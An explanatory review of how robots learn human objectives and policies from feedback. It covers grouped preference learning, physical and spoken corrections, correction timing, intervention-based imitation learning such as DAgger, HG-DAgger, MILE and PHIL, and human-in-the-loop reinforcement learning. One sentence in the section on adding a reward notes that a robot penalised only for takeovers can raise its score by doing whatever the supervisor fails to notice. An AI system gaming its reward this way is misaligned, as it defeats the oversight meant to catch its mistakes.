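A company that sells thousands of robots could learn one reward function from all its customers' answers, a separate one for each customer, or a few for groups of similar customers. Pooling all the answers provides plenty of data but can override the preferences of a minority. If six users in ten want the detour around the laptop and four want the short path, a pooled reward function may give everyone the detour. Individual reward functions avoid this, but each has to be learned from one person's answers. They also take more work to check. In the United States, for example, regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons, and a different learned policy for each wearer would multiply that work.

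Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a method called PREC that learns a few reward functions for groups of users. Users label short clips of movement as good or bad instead of comparing two motions. PREC first trains a neural network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. This gives all the groups a shared description of movement that users' labelling mistakes cannot distort.

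The designer then chooses the number of groups, and PREC alternates between two steps. It assigns each user to the group whose reward function best predicts that user's labels, then retrains each group's reward function on its members' labels. Labels from everyone else also count, with a weight of 0.05, so that a group with only two or three members doesn't fit their mistakes too closely. After eight rounds, PREC trains one policy for each group.

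Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as stability and energy efficiency. With 50 labels per user, PREC grouped the users better than the alternatives did, especially when there were more groups. On the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well separated the groups are, PREC scored 0.64 with two groups, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27.

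Kim and colleagues judged the resulting policies by three measures of how well a whole population fares. Suppose the pooled detour gives the six careful users a satisfaction of 0.9 and the four hurried ones 0.2. The mean is 0.62, the average for the worst-off 30% is 0.2, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality, is 0.49. If two policies gave each group what it wanted, all three figures would be 0.9.

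With 50 or 100 labels per user and no labelling errors, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures for every simulated robot. This mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The small weight for outsiders' labels made a noticeable difference in some cases, such as one of the walking robots, where it raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off users from 0.36 to 0.48.

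The best method depends on how many questions each person is willing to answer. In another test with a hopping robot, PREC clearly outperformed both individual and pooled reward functions when users gave between 10 and 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, individual reward functions had the highest mean and geometric mean. Pooling worked well for the worst-off users when there were few labels, but much worse as the number of labels grew from 100 to 500.

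PREC was tested only on simulated users, who all judged the same three features and called a clip good if it scored above 0.5. This uniformity suited a method based on grouping. Real people also differ in how strict they are, so two users who rank every motion identically may give different labels, and PREC could put them in different groups. Comparisons avoid this problem because users with the same ranking will choose the same motion, however strict they are.

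## What a correction says about the person's objective

A person who dislikes how a robot arm is carrying their coffee may push the arm without waiting to be asked. Robots have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual way of handling contact, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path, so it gives way to the push and returns to the path once the person lets go. Shared control has a similar limit, as Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. The person can change the motion briefly, but the robot's long-term behaviour stays the same.

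Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that when a person pushes a robot arm, the push is evidence about what the person wants. The robot chose its path because that path scored best under its cost function. If the person had to push the arm off that path, the cost function is probably wrong, and the direction of the push suggests how to change it.

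### From a push to a new weight

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method. The cost of a path is again a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table, and the robot treats the person's pushes as evidence about the hidden weights. It plans as in hindsight optimisation, but keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief.

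A push acts at a single point, but someone who presses a cup down towards the table presumably wants it lower for more than an instant. The robot therefore spreads the push along its planned path, as if the path were an elastic band fixed at both ends. It treats the bent path as the one the person wants, adds up each feature along both paths, and moves each weight against the difference:

new weight = old weight − α · (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

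Suppose height has a weight of 0.5 and the robot measures the cup's height at ten points along the path. The heights add up to 10 on the planned path and 7 on the bent path. With a step size α of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 · (7 − 10) = 0.8. The larger weight penalizes height more, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

The rule follows from applying the noisily rational model to whole paths. A person is more likely to push for the bent path if it meets their objective better than the planned one, and less likely if pushing takes a lot of effort. If w is the feature's penalty weight and ΔΦ is the change in the feature, the log-probability of the bent path is approximately −w · ΔΦ minus a penalty for effort. The robot's initial belief about w is a bell curve centered on w₀ with variance α, which subtracts (w − w₀)² / 2α from the total. The effort penalty doesn't depend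 on w, so the total is highest at w = w₀ − α · ΔΦ, where the step size α reflects how unsure the robot was at the start.

The bend is proportional to the force, so pushing twice as hard changes the height about twice as much and moves the weight about twice as far. The robot also repeats the update at every time step during the push. Someone with weak arms would teach it more slowly, unless the designer made the path bend more easily for them.

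Updating the weights, instead of only following the bent path, lets a robot apply a correction in places the person hasn't touched. If the person pushes the cup down over one table, the robot will also carry it lower over the next. In a simulation, a robot that updated its weights followed the preferred path around a laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

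Ten people tested the method on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. In one task the robot failed to keep the cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, people pushed for less time and with less force, and the arm's motion was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for plain impedance control. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One person said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make the robot "fall into another mode".

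The baseline was weak, because an impedance-controlled robot cannot learn. Losey and colleagues also chose the objective and showed participants the desired motion, so the study, like the scout game, shows that people can pass on an objective they have been given. Each task had only one wrong weight, so the robot couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature.

### What a push changes by accident

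When the robot tracks more than one feature, a correction can change the wrong weight. It is hard to push a seven-joint arm so that only one feature changes, and a person who presses the cup down may also tilt it. Suppose tilt has a weight of 0.5 too, and the push raises the summed tilt from 2 to 4. The same rule lowers the weight on tilt to 0.5 − 0.1 · (4 − 2) = 0.3. The robot learns to keep the cup low, but it also wrongly infers that the person minds spilt coffee less. The person then has to push again to correct the weight on tilt.

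Losey and colleagues propose updating only one weight at a time, because they assume that the person is trying to change a single feature at any moment. A perfect push would then change the features in the same way as altering that feature's weight and replanning. Calculating this for every feature is too slow, so the robot assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. It then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, measured on a common scale set by the designer. In the example, height changed by 3 and tilt by 2, so the robot raises the weight on height and leaves the weight on tilt alone. If the push had tilted the cup by 4, the robot would have updated only the weight on tilt, which the person didn't mean to change.

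The first test used a simulated person who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body while pushing it down. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight at once, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weights on height and cup angle were both wrong. Updating one weight at a time led to significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. When both weights were wrong, the final weights were also significantly better. When only the height weight was wrong, the robot was better at keeping the cup's angle right but ended up significantly further from the right height.

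People thought that the one-at-a-time robot interpreted their corrections better and needed less undoing. The researchers had told them which version they were using and how it worked, which may have influenced these ratings. Knowing this may also have changed how people pushed, since someone who knows that the robot learns one thing at a time can correct one thing at a time. The two versions did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. The evidence for the simpler update is therefore fairly good when several things are wrong, but weak when only one is.

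Both versions treat each push as independent evidence, although pushes are often related. Someone guiding a cup around a laptop may push it out to the left and then back to the right. On its own, the second push suggests that the person wants the cup nearer the laptop. Li and colleagues therefore extend the method to sequences of corrections. Both versions also need the right features. If the person pushes because of something the robot has no feature for, the robot will attribute the push to a feature it does have.

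### When people step in

The update uses how a person pushed the arm but not when, although the timing is also informative. Suppose an arm is carrying a block towards a red hole, and the person grabs the arm just as it starts to descend. If a correction at that moment has a probability of 0.3 when the person wants the blue hole and 0.05 when they want the red one, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief that the person wants blue from 0.5 to 0.86 before the person has moved the arm.

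In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea on recordings of 120 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put shapes into holes of the right colour, and could grab the arm at any time. The researchers had made some of the robot's targets slightly off or wrong. They told participants that the robot was learning and that successes would earn a bonus, but the robot followed preset motions and everyone received the full bonus.

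A neural network learned to predict when people would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. It did better than a network that used only the efficiency of the path, the usual basis for noisily rational models of corrections. Wang and colleagues then combined the timing with a second model, which used where a person grabbed the arm and how they first moved it to predict where they would release it.

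For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's motion, the combined model inferred the goal significantly better than either model alone. When corrections from the last 10% were included, adding timing made inference worse, because people were by then grabbing the arm near the goal and the position of the grab already indicated it. Timing also didn't help when the robot could see where the person let go. Timing is useful mainly in the first moments of a correction, when a robot could begin to help with the rest of it.

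*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the same recordings to learn a value function, which here scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. Wang and Fitzgerald kept the 876 corrections made during the first 90% of the planned motion and turned them into comparisons, much as if the person had answered questions about which behaviour was better.

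Some of the pairs compare the corrected path after the person stepped in with the path the robot would otherwise have followed, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. The only assumption is that the correction was an improvement, not that it was the best possible motion. This is useful because a person who rescues a cup from the edge of a table may settle for any safe position.

The other pairs come from before the correction, when the person was only watching. They depend on how the person's opinion of the robot changed, and Wang tried two hypotheses about this. The first is that people keep track of the robot's errors and step in when enough have accumulated, so each moment is worse than the one before. The second is that the robot looks promising at first, reaches a peak and then gets worse. Nobody observes the peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating where it was and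 refitting the value function.

Wang tested how well each kind of pair helped infer the goal and predict when the person would step in. The errors below come from the runs used to choose the settings. The goal error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted distribution over goals matches the target exactly.

| Source of the pairs | Goal error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
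| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| After: matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

What people did with the arm was a better guide to their goal than the period before they touched it, but that earlier period was more useful for predicting when they would step in. In the final comparison, a model that combined matching points with steady decline did well at both tasks. It wasn't significantly better than matching points at inferring the goal, or than steady decline at forecasting when people would step in, but it means a designer doesn't have to choose between them. It also worked about as well on people who weren't in the training data.

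The steady-decline model did better than the peak model on both tasks, which is some evidence about how people judge a robot. But the peak model has to estimate more from the same data, so it might have done worse even if it described people correctly. Wang has also not yet used the learned value function to control a robot, so it is unknown whether people would need to correct such a robot less often.

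### Adding words

A person who pushes the arm away from the laptop can also say "keep away from the laptop", which tells the robot which feature the push was about. Earlier robots could take spoken corrections while they worked, but Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *QuickLAP* that these systems treated each instruction as clear and complete by itself. "Stay away!" is not clear or complete unless the robot also knows what the person was doing with their hands.

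QuickLAP gives the person's words to a language model, together with the change in features that the push caused. One call to the model picks out the features the person is talking about. A second call suggests how much to change each weight, and how confident the robot should be in that suggestion. For each feature, the update is:

new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

These are reward weights, so if the push increases a feature, that feature's weight goes up. ΔΦ is the change the push causes, and μ is the change the language model suggests. The variance σ² is large when the model's confidence in its suggestion is low. Λ is large for features the person did not mention, which keeps their weights from changing.

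Suppose the push increases the distance from the laptop by 0.3. With Λ equal to 1, the push alone would raise the weight on distance by 0.3. If the person also says "keep away from the laptop", the model might estimate a change of 0.8 with high confidence (σ² = 0.1). The weight then rises by (0.03 + 0.8) / 1.1 ≈ 0.75, close to the model's estimate. If the person only says "careful!", the model might estimate a change of 0.2 with low confidence (σ² = 9). The weight then rises by (2.7 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.29, almost the same as with the push alone. If the same push also increased the cup's tilt by 0.2 and the person said nothing about tilt, a Λ of 100 would limit the change in the weight on tilt to about 0.002.

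In a simulated arm task, learning from pushes alone left an error of 0.102 in the weights. QuickLAP reduced the error to 0.044, but a version that left the push out of the final update did about as well (0.043). Using the person's words only to pick out the relevant features hardly helped (0.100). In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 when the words were used only to pick out features, and 0.08 with QuickLAP.

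In simulation, the language model accounted for nearly all of the performance. Even in the version that left the push out of its update, the model received information about what the push had changed, along with the words. Performance dropped when Abi Nader and colleagues removed that information.

The push mattered more with real people than in simulation. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car by turning a steering wheel and talking. QuickLAP learned significantly more accurate weights than either pushes alone (p = 0.040) or the version that left the push out of its update (p = 0.015), and people ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and more collaborative than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use. Real users probably speak less clearly than simulated ones, so the car has to learn more from the push.

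Speech also makes the robot slower to learn. In the studies, recording took about a second, transcription one to two seconds, and each of the two language model calls 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, for a total of about 3 to 6 seconds. The arm motions in the study by Losey and colleagues lasted only 15 seconds. A robot could respond to the push at once and use the words for the rest of the task. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could bring the delay below a second.

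### What silence means

For most of a task, the person doesn't correct the robot, and the method of Losey and colleagues leaves the weights unchanged during that time. But their model of the person includes a penalty for effort, which implies that the lack of a correction is also evidence. If someone could easily have pushed the arm away from the laptop but didn't, they probably don't mind much where it goes.

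How much the robot can infer depends on how much effort pushing takes. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person minds the laptop and that they don't. A correction is worth 4 points to a person who minds and nothing to one who doesn't, and the effort of pushing subtracts 2 points. Under the noisily rational model, a person who minds has a 0.12 probability of not pushing, and a person who doesn't mind has a 0.88 probability. If the person doesn't push, the robot's belief that they mind falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

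If pushing takes 6 points of effort, as it might for someone with weak arms, both people will usually refrain from pushing, with probabilities of 0.88 and almost 1, so the absence of a push lowers the belief only to 0.47. A robot that assumed 2 points of effort for everyone would infer that its weakest users were the most satisfied, because they push least.

Inattention also weakens the evidence. If the penalty for pushing is again 2 points but the person is looking elsewhere half the time, their not pushing lowers the belief only to 0.37. A robot can't tell from the lack of a push whether the person is content or distracted, but it might be able to with a camera that shows where they are looking.

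In the recordings of 120 people, many participants waited until near the end of the robot's motion before correcting it, even though they believed that successes would earn them money. Some were perhaps giving the robot a chance to recover, or waiting until one short push would be enough. In either case, their earlier silence did not mean that they approved of where the arm was going. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe the moment of a correction as the point at which the person no longer tolerates the robot's error. On that view, silence means only that the person still tolerates the robot's behaviour, not that they like it.

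The threshold also depends on what people expect of the robot. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that people stepped in sooner with a robot that appeared more competent, and sometimes corrected it when it didn't need correcting. A robot that treats a lack of correction as approval may therefore rate its performance more harshly as it improves, and too leniently while people expect little of it.

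## Training a robot's policy on human takeovers

When a person takes over a robot arm and finishes a reach, they also show the robot how to move. The robot can use this demonstration to update its policy directly, without first estimating the person's objective. A takeover used as training data in this way is called an intervention.

The method was developed to address a weakness in behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train a policy from human examples. In cloning, a person demonstrates the task several times, and a neural network learns to predict the person's action from what the robot observes.

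### How small errors grow

A cloned policy has learned only from situations that the demonstrator reached. If the hand drifts two centimetres to one side of the cup, no recording may show what to do from there, so the next error becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage:

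J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. π is the robot's policy, π\* is the expert's, and ε is the probability that the robot picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² · 0.01 = 100. A 100-step task can cost at most 100, so the bound doesn't rule out the robot failing at every step.

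A simple example comes within a factor of three of that worst case. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance at each step of making its first mistake and can never recover from one. On average, 37 steps of a 100-step task will be bad, compared with 0.53 steps of a 10-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore produces about 70 times as many bad steps.

One partial remedy is to make fewer decisions. Many current policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out several of them before its next observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that people often justify long chunks this way. If the robot executes ten actions at a time, a task of 100 steps needs only ten decisions, but the robot can't react to anything that happens between them.

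### Labelling the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot run the policy, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
4. Repeat.

If the hand drifts to one side of the cup, the expert's label now shows how to get back. After enough rounds, and leaving out a small constant, the bound becomes:

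J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, Tε is 1 and the extra cost is at most u. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound falls from 100 to 5. If the robot can drop a glass, u may be close to 100 and the bound barely improves. Unlike in the earlier bound, ε in DAgger's bound is the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, where 1% may be harder to achieve.

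*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows quadratically with the task's length, whatever algorithm is used and even if it can query the expert. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning often does better than its reputation suggests. It trains the policy with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the policy uses one rule throughout the task, this gap then grows only linearly. DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions.

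The main analysis by Foster and colleagues assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy, which may not be true for a robot that sees less than the person teaching it. They also expect that questioning the expert helps in practice, for reasons that current theory captures poorly. The quadratic bound is therefore best read as a worst case for a cloned policy, and many cloned policies will do better.

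### Letting the person decide

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In its general form, a weighted coin toss at every step determines whether the robot executes the expert's action or its own. When a driver turns the wheel, the car may respond late or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people then change how they steer, so the labels get worse. They compare this with pilots who overcorrect until the aircraft starts to oscillate.

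In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems to be getting into danger. They keep full control until they choose to hand it back. The system records the person's actions only during these takeovers and adds them to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and further cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. They suspect that the drivers' sense of lag caused this. They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver.

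The method requires a person who can spot danger and react quickly, and it does not use data from the periods when that person leaves the robot alone.

### What else a takeover shows

A takeover also suggests that something was wrong just before it. The reinforcement-learning method RLIF uses takeovers as its only reward signal, giving a negative reward when the person intervenes and zero otherwise. Other methods copy both the robot's actions and the person's, but weight them differently.

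Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model why the person stepped in. They assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and take over if the difference is worth the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(own action) − average Q(expected robot actions) − c)

Q is the value of an action in the current situation, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, and c is 1. If the jar is glass and the Q of the person's own action is 3 higher than that of the robot's, the person takes over with probability Φ(3 − 1) = 0.98. If the jar is plastic and the difference is only 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.5 − 1) = 0.31.

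The robot doesn't have access to Q, but if people are noisily rational, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities under the person's policy. MILE can therefore put the policy it is training into the formula, along with a second network for what the person expects of the robot. The policy then has to fit both what the person did during takeovers and their decisions to leave the robot alone the rest of the time.

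MILE was tested on a real arm that had to push an octagonal block through a tight hole. A policy that initially could not do the task reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while methods based on copying barely improved. In simulation, MILE matched or beat every alternative on four tasks, but the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which presumably helped it. In a study with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained to classify them, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in.

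The model uses only the current moment and assumes that people know what the robot is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limitations. Wang's work on 876 recorded corrections suggests that the first limitation matters. In five of six models, including one adapted from MILE, shuffling the order of the preceding moments made it harder to predict when people would step in. The adapted model was significantly worse than Wang's combined model at both inferring goals and predicting corrections, but it learned value functions instead of a policy, so this was not a direct test of MILE.

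### Stepping in before the error

People could intervene earlier if they could see what the robot was about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, give them a preview and then use each takeover to teach the robot about situations it has not yet reached. Their main test is a driving simulator:

1. The policy picks an action, and the system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps (one second) if it keeps repeating that action. The predicted path appears on the screen as a row of dots.
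2. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over for those ten steps.
3. The system stores the person's action as an example to copy.
4. For each of the next four predicted positions, it also stores a preference pair in which the person's action is better than the car's.
5. Training makes the policy more likely to copy the person and to favour the better action in each pair.

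The pairs in the fourth step are partly guesswork. If the person steers left to avoid a parked car, the system labels the same steering as correct 0.4 seconds further along the original path, where a sharper turn might be needed. Looking further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations but makes the labels less reliable. In the simulator, success peaked when the system looked four steps ahead.

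After 10,000 training steps supervised by a real person, which took 12 minutes, the policy completed 76% of test drives. The person was in control for 29% of those steps. The best earlier method completed 46% of test drives, with the person in control 49% of the time.

In a test where a trained network replaced the person, the full method reached 81%. It reached 42% without the preference pairs, so the preview alone does not explain the result, and only 4% without copying. All the experiments were simulated, and Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the right action.

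*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, which previews the motion of real robot arms. Every half second, the policy predicts the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion. The operator wears a headset that draws the robot hand's predicted path in the real workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller.

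The policy keeps predicting actions during the takeover, although the arm no longer follows them. The system pairs each rejected chunk (A⁻) with the 30 actions (A⁺) that the arm carried out from the same position. When a prediction looks right, the operator lets go. That prediction counts as accepted, so the system does not use it as a bad example. PHIL's labels are less speculative than those of Cai and colleagues because both chunks start from a position the arm actually reached.

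The loss for each pair is:

−log σ(β · (ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

ℓ measures how poorly the policy reproduces a chunk, β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose β is 1, and the policy has a loss of 0.5 on the rejected chunk and 1.5 on the correction. It still favours the rejected chunk, and the pair's loss is −log σ(−1) = 1.31. If training reverses the two values, the pair's loss falls to 0.31.

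The loss depends only on the difference between the two values. It would also fall to 0.31 if the policy got no better at the correction but its loss on the rejected chunk rose to 2.5, in which case the policy would have learned what to avoid but not what to do. PHIL therefore also keeps training on the original demonstrations. In the driving test, the success rate without copying was 4%, which suggests that this kind of copying matters a lot.

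### How much the preview helps

Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each method used five correction episodes per condition. With a diffusion policy, mean success was 70.3% for PHIL and 44.0% for HG-DAgger, compared with 30.0% without corrections. With a pretrained VLA, tested on all the tasks except the banana, mean success was 76.9% for PHIL and 57.8% for HG-DAgger, compared with 31.6% without corrections.

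This comparison changes two things at once, since PHIL's operators had the preview and HG-DAgger's did not. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects for the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

| Correction episodes | Copying (HG-DAgger) | Preference pairs (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Five without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| Five with the preview | 40% | 54% |
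| Three without and two with | 52% | 12% |

The policy without corrections averaged 16%. Preference pairs worked better than copying with the preview and slightly worse without it. On mixed data, simple copying did about as well as PHIL at its best, but PHIL fell to 12%, no better than the uncorrected policy. Each average covers only 100 trials, so the gap between 54% and 52% could be chance, but PHIL's fall is too large to be.

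One possible reason is that early and late corrections conflict. A person who steps in early usually moves towards the carrot, while one who steps in late may first have to back away from it. If the policy can't tell these situations apart, the pairs train it to make opposite movements. Whatever the cause, a company that used PHIL would have to control how its operators intervene, because late corrections can ruin the result.

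Late corrections also taught the robot to make needless recoveries, such as backing away from an object when nothing had gone wrong. In a separate test by Jiang and colleagues, policies trained by copying made 214 needless recoveries in 120 successful runs when the corrections came from operators without the preview, and 21 when the operators had it.

The robot has no information about why the person backed away. If many corrections near the carrot begin with the hand lifting and retreating, a policy that copies them may learn to do the same near a carrot. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both groups, so their number doesn't explain the difference. The habit weakened as the researchers added more ordinary demonstrations. With the banana, needless recoveries fell from 21 to 9 in ten runs as demonstrations rose from three to nine.

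However, avoiding recovery motions can leave a robot unprepared for its own mistakes. DAgger was meant to teach a robot to recover from them, but a person who always steps in early keeps it from making any. If the robot later misses the carrot, it may never have seen what to do next. The count covered only successful runs, so it can't show whether policies trained on early corrections are worse at recovering from real errors. Copying worked best on a mixture of early and late corrections, which suggests that some recoveries are worth teaching.

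### Adding a reward

A policy that only copies people cannot discover a faster or more reliable motion. Reinforcement learning can find one by trial and error, and human takeovers can limit the damage along the way. Most methods that combine the two need separate information about reward, as Korkmaz and Bıyık point out. RLIF avoids this need by penalising takeovers, but its robot can then improve its score by doing whatever the supervisor fails to notice.

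HIL-SERL, a system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and takeovers together with the robot's own attempts. Its learning algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from actions somebody else chose. The algorithm evaluates a correction like any other experience, so if the correction was clumsy, the robot can learn to do something better.

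Takeovers make rewards harder to interpret. If the robot pushes a cup to the edge of the table and a person rescues it, the task can still succeed. The reward at the end then follows the bad push as well as the rescue, so the robot may learn to value pushing cups to the edge. Success during training can also mislead researchers, because a person may have saved the run.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) measures how much human intervention the robot needs as well as how often it succeeds by itself. Training starts with 20 successful demonstrations of each task, and a person then corrects the robot with a hand controller as it practises. The method shapes the critic, the network that estimates how valuable an action is, around actions close to those the person chose. The five tasks range from precision assembly to long jobs with deformable objects.

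Physical Intelligence uses a different approach, called RECAP, to train large pretrained policies. *π∗0.6* (2025) applies it to a successor of π0.5, the VLA used in *SAPS* and *Assistron*. A value function estimates the return to expect from the current situation, and an action's advantage is how much better things go than expected. RECAP reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no label and trains the policy with that label as an extra input. An action would typically get a positive label if the expected return rose from 0.6 to 0.8 after it, and a negative label if the expected return fell to 0.3. The policy can learn from both good and bad attempts this way, and in use it receives the positive label.

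*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops. Its value function learns from demonstrations, autonomous runs and human corrections, but the method labels every correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage. The robot therefore learns from a correction even if that estimate is wrong, and also learns operators' mistakes as good behaviour. HIL-SERL's approach would in principle avoid this problem.

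### The remote operator and the resident

In most of these experiments, the person who takes over stands near the robot or watches a simulation. A company could instead employ remote operators to help its robots in homes and workplaces, and use each takeover as training data. For example, if a home robot got stuck while unloading a dishwasher, an operator in another city could watch through its cameras and control it to finish the job.

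An operator who takes over a robot in someone's kitchen sees the room, and so may anyone who later handles the recording. How much a company has to record depends on the method. HG-DAgger needs only the periods when the operator was in control, while MILE and RECAP also learn from the periods when the robot acted on its own. The methods that get the most from each intervention therefore tend to need more footage of the home. A resident might agree to let an operator see the home during a takeover but not to let the company train on the recording, and visitors may not have agreed to either.

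The operator mostly watches. Cai and colleagues describe constant monitoring as a heavy mental load, which a preview can reduce. An operator supervising several robots would have less attention for each and take over later, and a delay on the video link would make takeovers later still. The robots would then learn from more of the late corrections that produced needless recoveries. Operators are also needed less as the robot improves. In the last round of the HG-DAgger driving experiment, the expert supplied fewer labels because the car could already avoid danger on its own. Operators might reasonably ask to be paid for the lasting value of their recordings as well as for their hours.

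The robot mainly learns the operator's skill from these takeovers. If the operator puts a mug on the nearest shelf, the policy learns to put mugs there, even if the resident can't reach that shelf. An HG-DAgger label doesn't show whether the operator took over because the grasp was slipping or because the resident keeps her mugs lower down. The preference pairs in PHIL don't show this either, because they record what the operator preferred. The researchers could ignore this problem in their experiments because they had defined success in advance, as a folded towel or a lemon in a drawer.

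The absence of a takeover is even weaker evidence of what the resident wants, because the operator may only have thought that stepping in was not worth the effort. A busy operator would step in when a plate is about to fall but would ignore a badly placed mug. A policy trained to count the absence of a takeover as approval would treat the mug's position as acceptable, although nobody asked the resident.

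A company could have operators teach motions that nearly everyone wants, such as gripping a plate securely, and let residents decide where things go. Vision-language-action models already take written instructions, so a resident could write "mugs on the lower shelf" to guide the policy without retraining it. But the operators would need to see the same instruction, or they might keep correcting the robot for doing what the resident had asked.

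## Assistance as a cooperative game with a hidden objective

Most methods of learning from feedback treat the person's behaviour as evidence for the robot to interpret. But people who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently. Someone showing a robot where the mugs go, for example, might put the first one on the shelf slowly, in full view of the camera. In an assistance game, the person chooses actions partly for what they will teach the robot, and the robot can take this into account when it interprets those actions.

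### Two players and one reward function

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its first name, CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using this for assistance. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself every morning. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the owner's reward. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that assuming efficient behaviour leaves no room for teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show a learner where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

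A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of world states, which both players observe;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and some parameters θ;
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ;
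- a discount factor.

At the start, only the person knows θ, which in the two-cup example specifies the cup they want. At every step, both players choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Both therefore benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, although the game has no separate reward for teaching or learning.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes hindsight optimisation as one of the early, small assistance games, though the method assumes that the robot's help does not change what the person does. CIRL drops that assumption, so it can model why a person would teach the robot.

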